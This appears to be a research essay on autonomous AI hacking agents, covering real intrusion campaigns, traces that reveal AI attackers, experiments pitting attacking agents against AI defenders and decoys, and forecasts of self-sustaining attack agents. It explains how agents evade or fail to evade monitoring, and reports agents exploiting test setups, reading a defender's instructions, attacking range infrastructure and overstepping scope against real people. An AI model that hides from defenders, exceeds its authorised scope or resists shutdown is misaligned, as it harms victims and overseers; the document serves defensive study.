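The best-documented ARTEX campaign shows that such attacks can be highly visible and still achieve a lot. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. In October 2026, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. More than 151,000 attempts failed and none succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Failures peaked at 2,900 a minute on 11 October. Automatic lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts.

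In the retry formula, this attack had a tiny p and a large d. The group did far better with stolen credentials for cloud applications run by ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT service providers. Nobody has established how the group stole them. The credentials let the agents log in as trusted applications, without guessing anyone's password. The agents tried them on more than 2,250 tenants (Microsoft's term for its customers' separate cloud environments), and once made over 200 logins in less than four minutes.

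On 15 October, the security firm Huntress saw an application in one tenant give itself the highest administrator role. Microsoft's security software has a specific alert for this change. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on its network the same day. It discovered the misuse of its applications' credentials on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, and took several services offline.

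By then the agents had been inside many customers' systems. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised logins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, it had found login attempts from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, which had succeeded at more than 300. A successful login does not prove that the attackers took any data, and the number of tenants they compromised is unknown. Many intrusions took place despite the noise, which mainly helped investigators find the victims afterwards, because the logins came from the same range of addresses.

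Some of the conspicuous activity may have had little to do with AI. Huntress noted that the logins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Ordinary password-guessing programs are just as conspicuous. An operator who tells an agent to try every customer on a list has already chosen a method that is easy to notice, so campaigns like this one are weak evidence about how well the underlying model could judge what defenders see.

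Speed can also make stealth unnecessary. In another case that Microsoft described, an agent began by searching for exposed secrets on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Five minutes later it was taking data from the victim's cloud store of keys and passwords. If staff had taken ten minutes to get to an alert, they would have been too late to prevent the theft.

### Traces that only an AI model leaves

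Agents can also expose their operations in ways that human intruders rarely do. CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that, between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the company captured requests that ARTEX agents had sent to its decoys, which imitated services that provide access to AI models. The requests contained the working memory of the agents' operations.

The agents in these campaigns were noticed because whoever runs a model service can read the record that the scaffold sends on every turn. In the largest campaign, agents stole API keys for AI services and used them to pay for their own operation. When they used a service without knowing who ran it, its operator could read the whole record, and Amazon ran some of these services.

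The operators' instructions required the agents to send all outgoing traffic through intermediary servers, which hide where it comes from. But the captured records included prompts in simplified Chinese and Chinese time-zone settings, which helped Amazon link the campaigns, with moderate confidence, to groups connected to China. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on systems it didn't monitor.

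An agent's timing can also reveal it. In a December 2026 study, Amazon described an intruder on one of its decoys that carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a typing error. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that about a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could not have used them. It concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. This timing would be harder to notice on a busy server, where plenty of legitimate software also works fast.

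Invented facts also leave traces. A login request with a made-up account number, for example, creates an entry in the victim's logs. In an intrusion investigated by the security firm Sysdig, an attacker using AI models tried to reach cloud accounts that did not exist, some with numbers that ran up or down in sequence. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* lists these attempts among the signs that AI was involved. The attacker still gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. A person was probably directing this attack, but an agent working alone could make the same error.

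AI can make some traces of an attack harder to recognise. Trend Micro studied two groups whose agents wrote many of their hacking tools during the attack. Security software that looks for known tools was less likely to detect these new ones. Defenders then have to rely more on an intruder's behaviour, which is also what makes ARTEX most conspicuous.

### The attacks missing from the record

All of these cases come from attacks that someone discovered. An agent quiet enough to escape notice would not be among them, so they can't show what share of agents get caught. They also can't show whether agents are noisier than human intruders with the same aims.

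Recognising that an intruder used AI is a separate problem. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that proving it remains hard in practice, and describes one case as unusual because the attacker had left the development framework on a device Sophos could examine. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that AI tools had left on the machines running them. This kind of evidence is more likely to come from careless operators, so a careful one may be counted as an ordinary human hacker or not counted at all.

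Noisy tools can apparently go unnoticed for some time. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that an ARTEX attack on the security company Barracuda spread from an unused cloud key to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. The agent that attacked a European telecom company ran for more than two weeks. Even when an attack produces alerts, whether anyone acts on them depends on the defender.

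A fairer test would put agents and human testers on the same monitored network, give both the same instruction to stay quiet, and count the alerts and successes for each. As a first step, Dawson and Wood propose checking whether commercial detection software flags the same behaviour as their AI judges.

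## What happens when the defender responds

If Marlow Freight's staff notice an intruder, they can change passwords, disconnect machines and plant false information during the attack. The agent then has to adapt its plan to what they do.

### How adapting differs from planning

An agent plans its route through a network based on its understanding of that network. On a range without defenders, that understanding may be incomplete, but it doesn't go out of date. For example, a password that opened Marlow's file server in the first hour still works in the fifteenth.

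When a defender responds, the agent's record becomes less reliable over time. Suppose Marlow's staff react to an alert by replacing passwords at random, each with a 10% chance of changing every hour. A password the agent found five hours ago has a 59% chance of still working, and a route that needs four such passwords has a 12% chance. After 15 hours, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, the route's chance falls to about 0.2%. The agent can test its old passwords, but every failed login alerts the staff again.

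Defenders can also plant false information, such as a file containing a fake administrator's password. The agent may read the file correctly but still mistake the password for a real one.

A method that has already worked for the agent may later become a trap. If staff spot the agent using a backup account on Monday, they might leave the account open, watch it, and add a fake payroll file. The login still works on Tuesday, so an agent that treats a working password as proof of a safe route has no reason to stop.

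AI agents should in principle cope with fake machines better than older attack software does. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a fake machine after selecting it, whereas an agent can reconsider if it notices signs of deception.

### The same attacker with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same practice networks with and without AI agents defending them. The paper's headline figures for attacker success are 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them.

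The smaller tests used MHBench, an open-source platform, and lasted an hour each. The researchers tried one defender on a single machine along a likely attack route, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with administrator rights on all the machines. The table shows how many hidden strings the attacker captured.

| Defenders | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
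| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little. On the smaller network, it secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw in the other server. The attacker still captured 60–70% of the strings in these runs, which is outside the headline range of 0–55%.

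The central defender stopped every attack for less than $7 in model fees. It did so mostly by securing the machines before the attacker made progress, so these runs are weak evidence of how an agent adapts once a defender starts to respond. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. At Marlow, that would protect the payroll data but take the booking site offline. The score counted only captured strings, so it didn't penalize defenders for making the servers unreachable.

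### Two larger ranges

The researchers also used two professional training ranges. One simulates a technology company's network. The other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate, better isolated networks. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network, every administrator's password and access to the monitoring software, all of which the attacker had to discover for itself.

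The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The table shows how many machines the attacker took over and how long each test lasted.

| Defender | Company network | Healthcare and government network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13, in 4 h 11 min | All, in about 48 h over five sessions |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13, in 12 h 9 min | None, in 6 h 53 min |
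| alias2-mini | 11 of 13, in 4 h 45 min | None, in 4 h 39 min |

The run against Opus 4.6 on the company network is the study's best evidence that an attacking agent can adapt. The defender changed every account password in the company's directory but left a factory password on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in to that software and found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. It then took control of the directory. The defender made the attack take three times as long but didn't stop it.

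The 55% in the headline comes from the fall from 11 machines to six, since six is 55% of 11. This fall is weaker evidence, because the attacker also took only six machines in another session without a defender, after some workstations crashed. The attacker ran only once against each defender, so chance could explain much of the difference.

On the healthcare and government network, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours looking for ways around the block and writing new tools, but nothing it tried worked.

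The alias2-mini defender never noticed the attack on that network. It put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the internal network while the attacker worked at the outer edge. The attacker still took nothing, because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place. Those protections may also have provided much of the defense in the Opus 4.6 run. The defended runs were also far shorter than the 48 hours an unopposed attacker had needed.

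On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But alias2-mini changed no directory passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out by turning off password logins on its own machine before setting up another way in. The attacker did as well as it had with no defender at all, because alias2-mini did nothing that blocked the attack after detecting it.

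### An attacker told to be quiet

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had instructed the attacker to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and avoid leaving traces, but it was still noisy. On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords, and on the other range the monitoring software produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. StealthBench tested agents without asking them to be discreet, so this result adds evidence that asking may not be enough.

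The researchers think they probably overestimated how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. A quieter attacker would have had longer to work before the passwords changed.

The attacker also exploited the test setup. During development, it read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords, from a machine the two agents shared. The researchers then separated the agents. When blocked, the attacker sometimes attacked the systems that ran the range, until its instructions excluded those systems.

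The comparison covers only four networks and one attacking model, Opus 4.6, which is well behind the current frontier and never completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The closest evidence for a newer model comes from Irregular's long scenarios, but Irregular has not said how much the monitoring tools in those scenarios contributed to GPT-6 Astra's failures.

### Imitating five hacking groups

In June, an overlapping team used the same two ranges to test whether an agent could pass for a known hacking group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6 the documented habits of three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one Chinese group (APT41) and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation attacked each range twice, once against each defending model, for a total of 20 experiments of about six hours each.

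The table shows how many machines the attacker took over on the company network.

| Imitated group | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |

The researchers counted all ten of these runs as successful attacks. On the healthcare and government network, they counted nine runs as successful defences and one as a draw. The attacker took machines there in only one run, when it gained two after the defender's session had ended.

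The split is a little less clean than it looks from the totals, because losing two machines counted as a defeat on one network and a successful defence on the other. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decides the outcome. That is plausible, but the networks also differed in their passwords and other protections, and comparing two networks can't separate these causes.

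How fast the defender noticed the attack made little difference. On the company network, the fastest detection took eight minutes, yet the attacker still took over 12 machines in that run. Changing factory passwords on the security software beforehand helped much more. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's management tool and used it to control other machines. Commands sent this way looked like ordinary administration, so the agents gained some stealth, apparently without aiming for it.

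### What the imitations say about attribution

Investigators identify hacking groups partly by the techniques they usually use. On the company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that anyone with a capable model could now pass as a state-backed group, which would undermine the sanctions and indictments that governments base on identifying the attacker.

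The evidence doesn't establish that the agents imitated their assigned groups. The agents' instructions came from the same public catalogue that the researchers used to score them, and many groups in it share techniques. To show imitation, an agent's actions would have to match its assigned group clearly better than the other four. The agents also used no custom malware and didn't try to destroy evidence, although some of the real groups are known for both. The researchers concede that the agents' overall activity bore little resemblance to that of their assigned groups.

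There is better support for the narrower claim that if many attackers adopt the same models and tools, investigators will learn less from the early stages of an intrusion about who is behind it. All 20 runs began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating.

Defenders will still have other clues, such as the language and time-zone settings that helped Amazon link ARTEX campaigns to China. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to identify the model and scaffold behind an attack. That could connect two intrusions, but it wouldn't identify the operator if thousands of people use the same tools.

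### Horizon3's decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, file or machine set up to reveal any intruder who touches it. Marlow might leave an invented administrator's password on the file server and set an alarm for anyone who tries it. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told Big Technology that AI models click on decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human hackers. Horizon3 sponsored the interview and promotes its own deception products in *Beyond the Perimeter*.

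The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a lower average, with models taking the bait 78.5% of the time. It summarises a study of 21 models by three Horizon3 researchers, Prinos, Brush and Denton. The 92% figure applies only to the four highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The lowest, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 61%, still well above the human figure.

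The models answered a questionnaire and did not attack a network. Each read 174 snapshots, such as file listings and server logs, and marked the lines that looked worth attacking and those that looked like traps. The human figure comes from an earlier study in which 47 people answered the same kind of questionnaire.

Models often identified a trap correctly and then attacked it. When a model flagged a suspected trap, it attacked anyway 73% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Across the 21 models, there was almost no link between recognising traps and avoiding them. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 identified traps in 98% of cases and attacked them in 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick identified them in 10% and attacked them at a similar rate, 68%.

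The models also marked more of the real weaknesses, 78% compared with 44% for the humans. If the two rates are comparable, neither group was good at telling real weaknesses from fake ones. The humans marked a slightly larger share of the real ones than of the fake ones, and the models marked about twice as many of both. The questionnaire had no penalty for marking a line, so marking many may have been sensible, but in an attack one wrong choice might set off the alarm.

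In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that the models had one fixed prompt, a single turn, and no tools or memory. The result also conflicts with a test by Tracebit, another security company, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including for Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has yet established which difference between the tests explains the conflicting results.

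Opus 4.6 took over machines in all ten of Balassone and colleagues' runs on the defended company network, so Antani's claim that AI models are "not good at all" on actively defended networks is too strong.

### Decoys that detect and decoys that protect

In the earlier human study, decoys also diverted attackers, reducing attacks on real weaknesses by 22%. Horizon3 found no significant effect of this kind for AI models, which tended to choose both the fake target and the real one. So a decoy at Marlow might alert the staff to an agent's arrival without keeping the agent away from the payroll data.

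A small experiment with working agents supports this. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small model try to steal records from a practice service. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions when the service exposed a real key, and in none of 20 when Ghifiardi closed the leak. Putting a fake key in the same place also kept the records safe in all 20 sessions, and it exposed the attacker in 19 of them.

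A decoy's position matters too. In an earlier test, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and put decoys beside it. The agent went straight to the real key and ignored the decoys. The test covered two sessions with another small model, but it shows that an agent with a working route may never reach a decoy.

Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another test, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and the system blocked the agent. Decoys rely on the assumption that only intruders touch them. If Marlow gives its staff AI assistants that explore files by themselves, the assistants will set off some false alarms.

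### Clean and contaminated tasks

A decoy can also waste an agent's time. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentLSD* by adding false clues to capture-the-flag tasks without changing the correct solution. Some clues pointed to fake administration pages or files, and others made a wrong answer look right.

Six models first attempted 11 tasks without traps and succeeded 41% of the time. GPT-5 did best, with 32 successes in 55 runs. The researchers then added traps to seven of the tasks. They reported results for the five that models had solved most often, since a trap can't much lower a success rate that is already near zero. Three models were tested against all 14 traps, and GPT-5 against five of the most damaging.

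Agents that still solved a contaminated task typically needed about 20 more turns. The effect on success varied much more between models. Gemma-4 31B lost almost no successes and GPT-5 lost some, while GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes when clues pointed it to a false target.

| Model | Trapped runs that touched a decoy | Solved after touching one | Solved without touching one |
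|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek touched decoys most often, but its performance didn't suffer. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about four for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that an agent's robustness depends more on leaving decoys than on avoiding them. The table alone can't prove this, because an agent that is already stuck may search more widely and so touch more decoys.

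The conclusion also applies only to networks that nobody is monitoring. AgentLSD had no defender, so an agent that briefly visited a decoy lost only a few turns. On a network where the first contact with a decoy alerts the staff, DeepSeek's tendency to try a decoy and move on would make it the easiest of the three to catch.

Golinelli and colleagues fixed their traps in advance, but a defender could change them during the attack. *Say Shibboleth* describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files based on what the agent has already done. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSnare's developers reported no real exploitation in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside the real weakness, reduced successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. The tests differed, so the figures don't show which design is better.

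### Failing to recognise a trap or failing to avoid it

Horizon3's results suggest that agents recognise traps and attack them anyway, but in another experiment agents mostly failed to recognise them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) sent agents to examine networks containing honeypots, which are fake machines that imitate real services. The agents ran on three reasoning models and identified 19% of the honeypots. When the researchers added known signs of a honeypot to the prompt and explained how to interpret them, the figure rose to 97%. The agents wrongly flagged the real service 0.7% of the time.

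Both versions of the agent collected nearly the same evidence, so the ordinary version usually saw the signs of a honeypot but did not treat them as suspicious. The added instructions covered common honeypot software, so they would probably help less against a fake password on one of Marlow's real servers, because the server itself behaves normally.

The two findings may be compatible. Horizon3 asked models in a questionnaire to look for traps, while Cordeiro and colleagues gave their ordinary agents no such cue. An agent may be able to recognise a trap when prompted to look for one, yet rarely consider the possibility during an attack.

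An agent can be right to attack a suspected trap. Suppose Marlow's file server holds seven files that look like administrator passwords, and five are decoys. An agent that knows these numbers should give any one file a 71% chance of being fake. If a real password earns 10 points and a decoy carries no penalty, the agent should try the file anyway. It should leave the file alone only if the penalty for setting off the alarm is more than 4 points. Neither the questionnaire nor AgentLSD imposed such a penalty, so an agent that named the trap and still took the bait may have judged its situation correctly.

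To find out why agents touch decoys, researchers could repeat the same attack, telling some agents exactly which items are decoys and leaving others to work it out. For half of each group, touching a decoy would end the run, and the prompt would say so. An agent that avoids labelled decoys but touches unlabelled ones has trouble recognising them. If it touches labelled decoys even when this ends the run, it is failing to act on what it knows.

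The test would also need genuine files that look suspicious, since an agent could otherwise score well by touching nothing. Human testers should face the same conditions. Researchers could measure an agent's suspicion without causing it by pausing the transcript and questioning a separate copy of the agent, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Some decoys should appear late in the run, because an agent's doubts can fade, as Mythos 5's did.

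## Which limits are likely to shrink as models improve

Many of the agents that fell for decoys or lost to AI defenders ran on models that were well behind the frontier by the end of 2026, so some of those weaknesses may already have shrunk. How far each weakness shrinks depends partly on how quickly models improve overall and partly on what causes that weakness.

### How fast the time horizon is growing

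AISI tracks progress with a cyber time horizon, the length of security task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

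Later models beat even the faster rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. Seven months of growth at the February rate would raise that to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best model of its time, so the projection for the best models would be somewhat higher. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on that April, solved the tasks of eight hours or more every time. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

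The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software tasks and got 4.2 months.

A third estimate comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The estimate therefore depends on the starting date almost as much as on the choice of tasks.

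### Why the task suite can no longer measure the best models

To estimate an 80% horizon, evaluators need tasks on which the model sometimes fails. If it always solves even the longest ones, the estimate depends on a guess about longer tasks that nobody has built. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt makes models fail more often. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But with the limit, a model that solves the same problems using fewer tokens will appear to have a longer horizon, so some of the measured growth may come from greater efficiency.

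Data on how long the tasks take human experts are also limited. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

METR has the same problem. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for the best public models. If that horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since, it would now be about 38 hours, more than twice the longest METR can measure reliably.

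The newest evidence therefore comes from whole networks. After the Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a jump from no successes to success in every completed run doesn't give a doubling time. It shows that the models' ability passed the level this network required, but not by how much.

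### The forecast for 2028–2030

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, forecast when agents might be able to run whole hacking campaigns by themselves. It calls such a system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. The agent must be able to carry out multi-stage attacks against well-defended networks, over weeks or longer, without human supervision. It must also keep its operation going, which includes finding computers to run on, paying for them, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

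IAPS sets the minimum standard using RAND's five-level scale, which runs from an amateur with $1,000 and several days to a leading state that can put 1,000 people and $1 billion into one operation. The agent has to match the third level, equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Established ransomware gangs operate at this level.

For the forecast, IAPS turned this standard into a single number, a 50% time horizon of one month of expert work, or about 192 hours. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches 192 hours is:

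months remaining = D × log₂(192 / h)

IAPS did this calculation for two sets of tasks. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, which is 4.9 doublings short of what the agent needs. If each doubling takes seven months, the agent would be possible in late 2028. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short. If each doubling takes eight months, the agent would be possible in the spring of 2030.

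IAPS called this a rough sketch and listed several reasons to doubt it. The trends may not continue. The tasks leave out some abilities that a campaign needs, including staying hidden for a long time and adapting to an opponent, and the date depends on whichever of these develops last. A 50% success rate is also too low for steps that allow only one attempt, but less reliable agents could become dangerous sooner if they can easily retry. If developers restricted access to their best models, attackers might have to wait for comparable models that anyone can download.

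### The forecast with newer numbers

Both of IAPS's doubling times are slower than the recent estimates. The table repeats its calculation with newer figures.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h 34 min, software, December 2025 (IAPS) | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| 1 h 20 min, cyber, mid-2025 (IAPS) | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
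| 1 h 20 min, cyber, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 3 h, cyber, February 2026 (Lyptus) | 5.7 months | 6.0 | Late 2028 |
| 12 h, software, May 2026 (METR) | 7 months | 4.0 | Autumn 2028 |
| 12 h, software, May 2026 (METR) | 4.2 months | 4.0 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1 h 30 min at 80% success, software, May 2026 (METR) | 4.2 months | 7.0 | Autumn 2028 |

Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 brings the cyber forecast forward by two years, although AISI measured the faster rate at 80% success and IAPS's starting point is at 50%. A newer starting horizon makes little difference by itself. With a seven-month doubling time, starting from METR's 12 hours gives nearly the same date as starting from GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes, because the horizon grew roughly as expected between the two measurements.

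METR's uncertainty about the starting horizon matters more. With a 4.2-month doubling time, the horizon would reach one month in March 2028 if it starts at the low end of METR's range (5 hours), or in December 2026 if it starts at the high end (61 hours).

Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back. Going from 50% to 80% success takes three more doublings, or about a year at the fastest rate. Under the half-life model, 99% success would take 6.1 more doublings than 50%, which moves the date from autumn 2027 to late 2029. The real delay could be longer, because the gap METR measured between 50% and 80% is already wider than that model predicts.

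The one-month threshold is also hard to reconcile with IAPS's own definition, because ten hackers working for three months do 30 months of work. If none of that work could run in parallel, the agent would need 4.9 more doublings, and the forecast would move from autumn 2027 to mid-2029. Much of a campaign probably can run in parallel, so the right threshold is likely between one and 30 months. IAPS offers six months as an alternative, which would add 2.6 doublings.

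All these dates depend on the assumption that progress on tasks without an opponent predicts success against one. The forecast has no starting value or doubling time for stealth or adaptation. If those abilities develop more slowly, the dates in the table are only the earliest at which such an agent could appear.

On tests without defenders, however, forecasters have been too cautious, as AISI was about Zero Energy.

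An agent could do serious harm well before it meets IAPS's definition. According to industry figures IAPS cites, human attackers take an average of about 11 hours from first access to their first attempt on the directory server, and about four days to launch ransomware. These are elapsed times for teams of varying size, so they don't convert directly into time horizons. But they suggest that an attack on a company like Marlow Freight takes far less than a month of expert work.

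### Four questions about each limit

The limits have different causes, but a single doubling time measures hacking ability as one quantity. Four questions help predict which limits will shrink first.

A limit is more likely to shrink if success gives a clear training signal. Developers can automatically reward an agent for obtaining a hidden string, but they have no simple way to reward good judgement about what a client wanted. A limit is also more likely to shrink if more computation helps, since an attacker can buy that without waiting for a better model, or if a scaffold can supply what the model lacks. It is less likely to shrink if the problem gets harder as opponents improve.

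| Limit | Clear training signal? | Does more computing effort help? | Can a scaffold help? | Harder as opponents improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
| False findings | If a program can test the claim | Somewhat | If a program can test the claim | Yes |
| Planning | Yes, but often only at the end | Yes | Yes, especially for weaker models | If the network changes |
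| Goal judgement | Rarely | Sometimes makes it worse | Partly | Not for scope |
| Stealth | Possible, but uncommon | Thinking helps, retrying can hurt | Partly | Yes |
| Adaptation | Only with a realistic opponent | Yes, if there is time | Partly | Yes |

**Step errors** should shrink fastest. A command usually either works or fails, so developers can reward success easily and often. Under the constant-hazard model, doubling the time horizon means halving the rate of errors the agent can't repair, so going from 12 hours to one month requires one-sixteenth as many unrepaired errors per hour of work. Steps that allow only one attempt will improve more slowly, because the agent can't retry and a larger budget doesn't help.

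**False findings** should keep getting rarer where a program can test the claim, such as whether a stolen password works, because developers can use the same test to train the model. Training a model to judge how important a finding is is harder, because the people who could check its judgment are expensive to hire.

Better defences will offset some of this progress. As defenders fix real flaws, false alarms make up a larger share of an agent's reports. Decoys add false leads that an ordinary test may confirm, such as a fake password that opens a fake server.

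**Planning** has a clear training signal, but it often comes late. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 42 hours, and developers can learn little from a single pass or fail at the end about which of the agent's decisions helped. They can reward intermediate milestones only if they know the route in advance, and agents trained this way may become better at following planned routes than at finding new ones.

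Even so, GPT-6 Astra's gains on long scenarios suggest that planning is improving quickly. But Irregular designed these scenarios to test planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps together, so the scores can't show how much each improved.

**Goal judgement** is less likely to improve just because models become more capable. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and badly designed training tasks or larger budgets can make overstepping worse. Improvement depends more on whether developers train models for good judgement.

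Scaffolds can reduce the damage an agent does without improving its judgement, for example by blocking connections to systems outside the scope. AISI took this approach after its own agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened before it resumed most of its tests. Authorised testers can also take both measures.

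**Adaptation** is hard to train because it requires a realistic opponent. An agent could practise against AI defenders, which can be run many times, but it would learn to beat those particular defenders. Marlow's staff may respond more slowly, make different mistakes or unplug a machine for reasons unrelated to the attack. More thinking can help the agent interpret what they do, but they may change the passwords before it finishes. A scaffold can also mark old facts as doubtful and retest them, but retesting may set off another alert.

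### Can training make agents quiet?

The two sets of expectations differ most on stealth. One view is that agents are noisy mainly because developers have rarely rewarded them for being quiet. If so, stealth could improve quickly once someone rewards it.

The StealthBench results give this view some support, because reckless agents often had a discreet solution available. A developer could score noise automatically by running ordinary detection software on a training network and subtracting points for each alert. IAPS expects highly autonomous agents to be better than existing malware at varying their behaviour and hiding their communications.

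The other view is that stealth depends on information the attacker doesn't have. Marlow's staff know which logins are normal, which files are fake and which alerts someone reads at night. None of this is in a model's training data. The agent can learn some of it by watching the network before acting, but then it loses much of its speed.

Improvements in agents and in detection could offset each other. Suppose an agent needs 20 actions to reach the payroll data, and each has a 3% chance of setting off an alert that someone follows up. The agent gets through unnoticed 54% of the time. If better detection doubles the risk per action to 6%, this falls to 29%. If training then teaches the agent to do the job in ten actions, the figure returns to 54%.

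Defenders can raise that risk. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, describes using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Defenders can also test their alerts against the same models that attackers use. AI defenders have already shut out an attacking agent on small networks.

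However, many organisations won't make these improvements soon. IAPS notes that regional utilities and healthcare providers have struggled to adopt even current good practice. An agent doesn't need stealth against a company where nobody reads the alerts. The limit may therefore last at well-staffed organisations but give the rest little protection.

The size of capable models also makes stealth harder. IAPS estimates that the files of a large open model take up about 150–800 gigabytes, roughly 100,000 times as much as a large piece of conventional malware. If an agent ran such a model inside Marlow's network, the files and heavy processor use would be conspicuous. If the model runs elsewhere, the agent needs a connection to it, which defenders can look for or cut. This trade-off will ease if smaller models become capable enough, but training can't remove it.

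The flat Evasion scores of OpenAI's two models could reflect either a lack of training or a lack of information. Stealth would not have improved if nobody rewarded it, and general skill would not have helped much if stealth depended on hidden information. A better test would train a model on networks where it loses points for triggering alerts, then try it on unfamiliar networks with different detection software. If it still triggered fewer alerts there, the problem was mostly a lack of training, but if it improved only on networks like those it had practised on, the missing information matters more.

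Both explanations are probably partly right, because they concern different mistakes. Training could teach an agent not to scan a whole network to find one machine, or delete five accounts to prove a flaw exists, which would remove much of the noise that gives away current tools. Training is much less likely to teach the agent that Marlow's web server has not logged in to the file server for three years.

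### Open-weight models and falling costs

Attackers can use a slightly older model if it is capable enough. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies. Defenders therefore have as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

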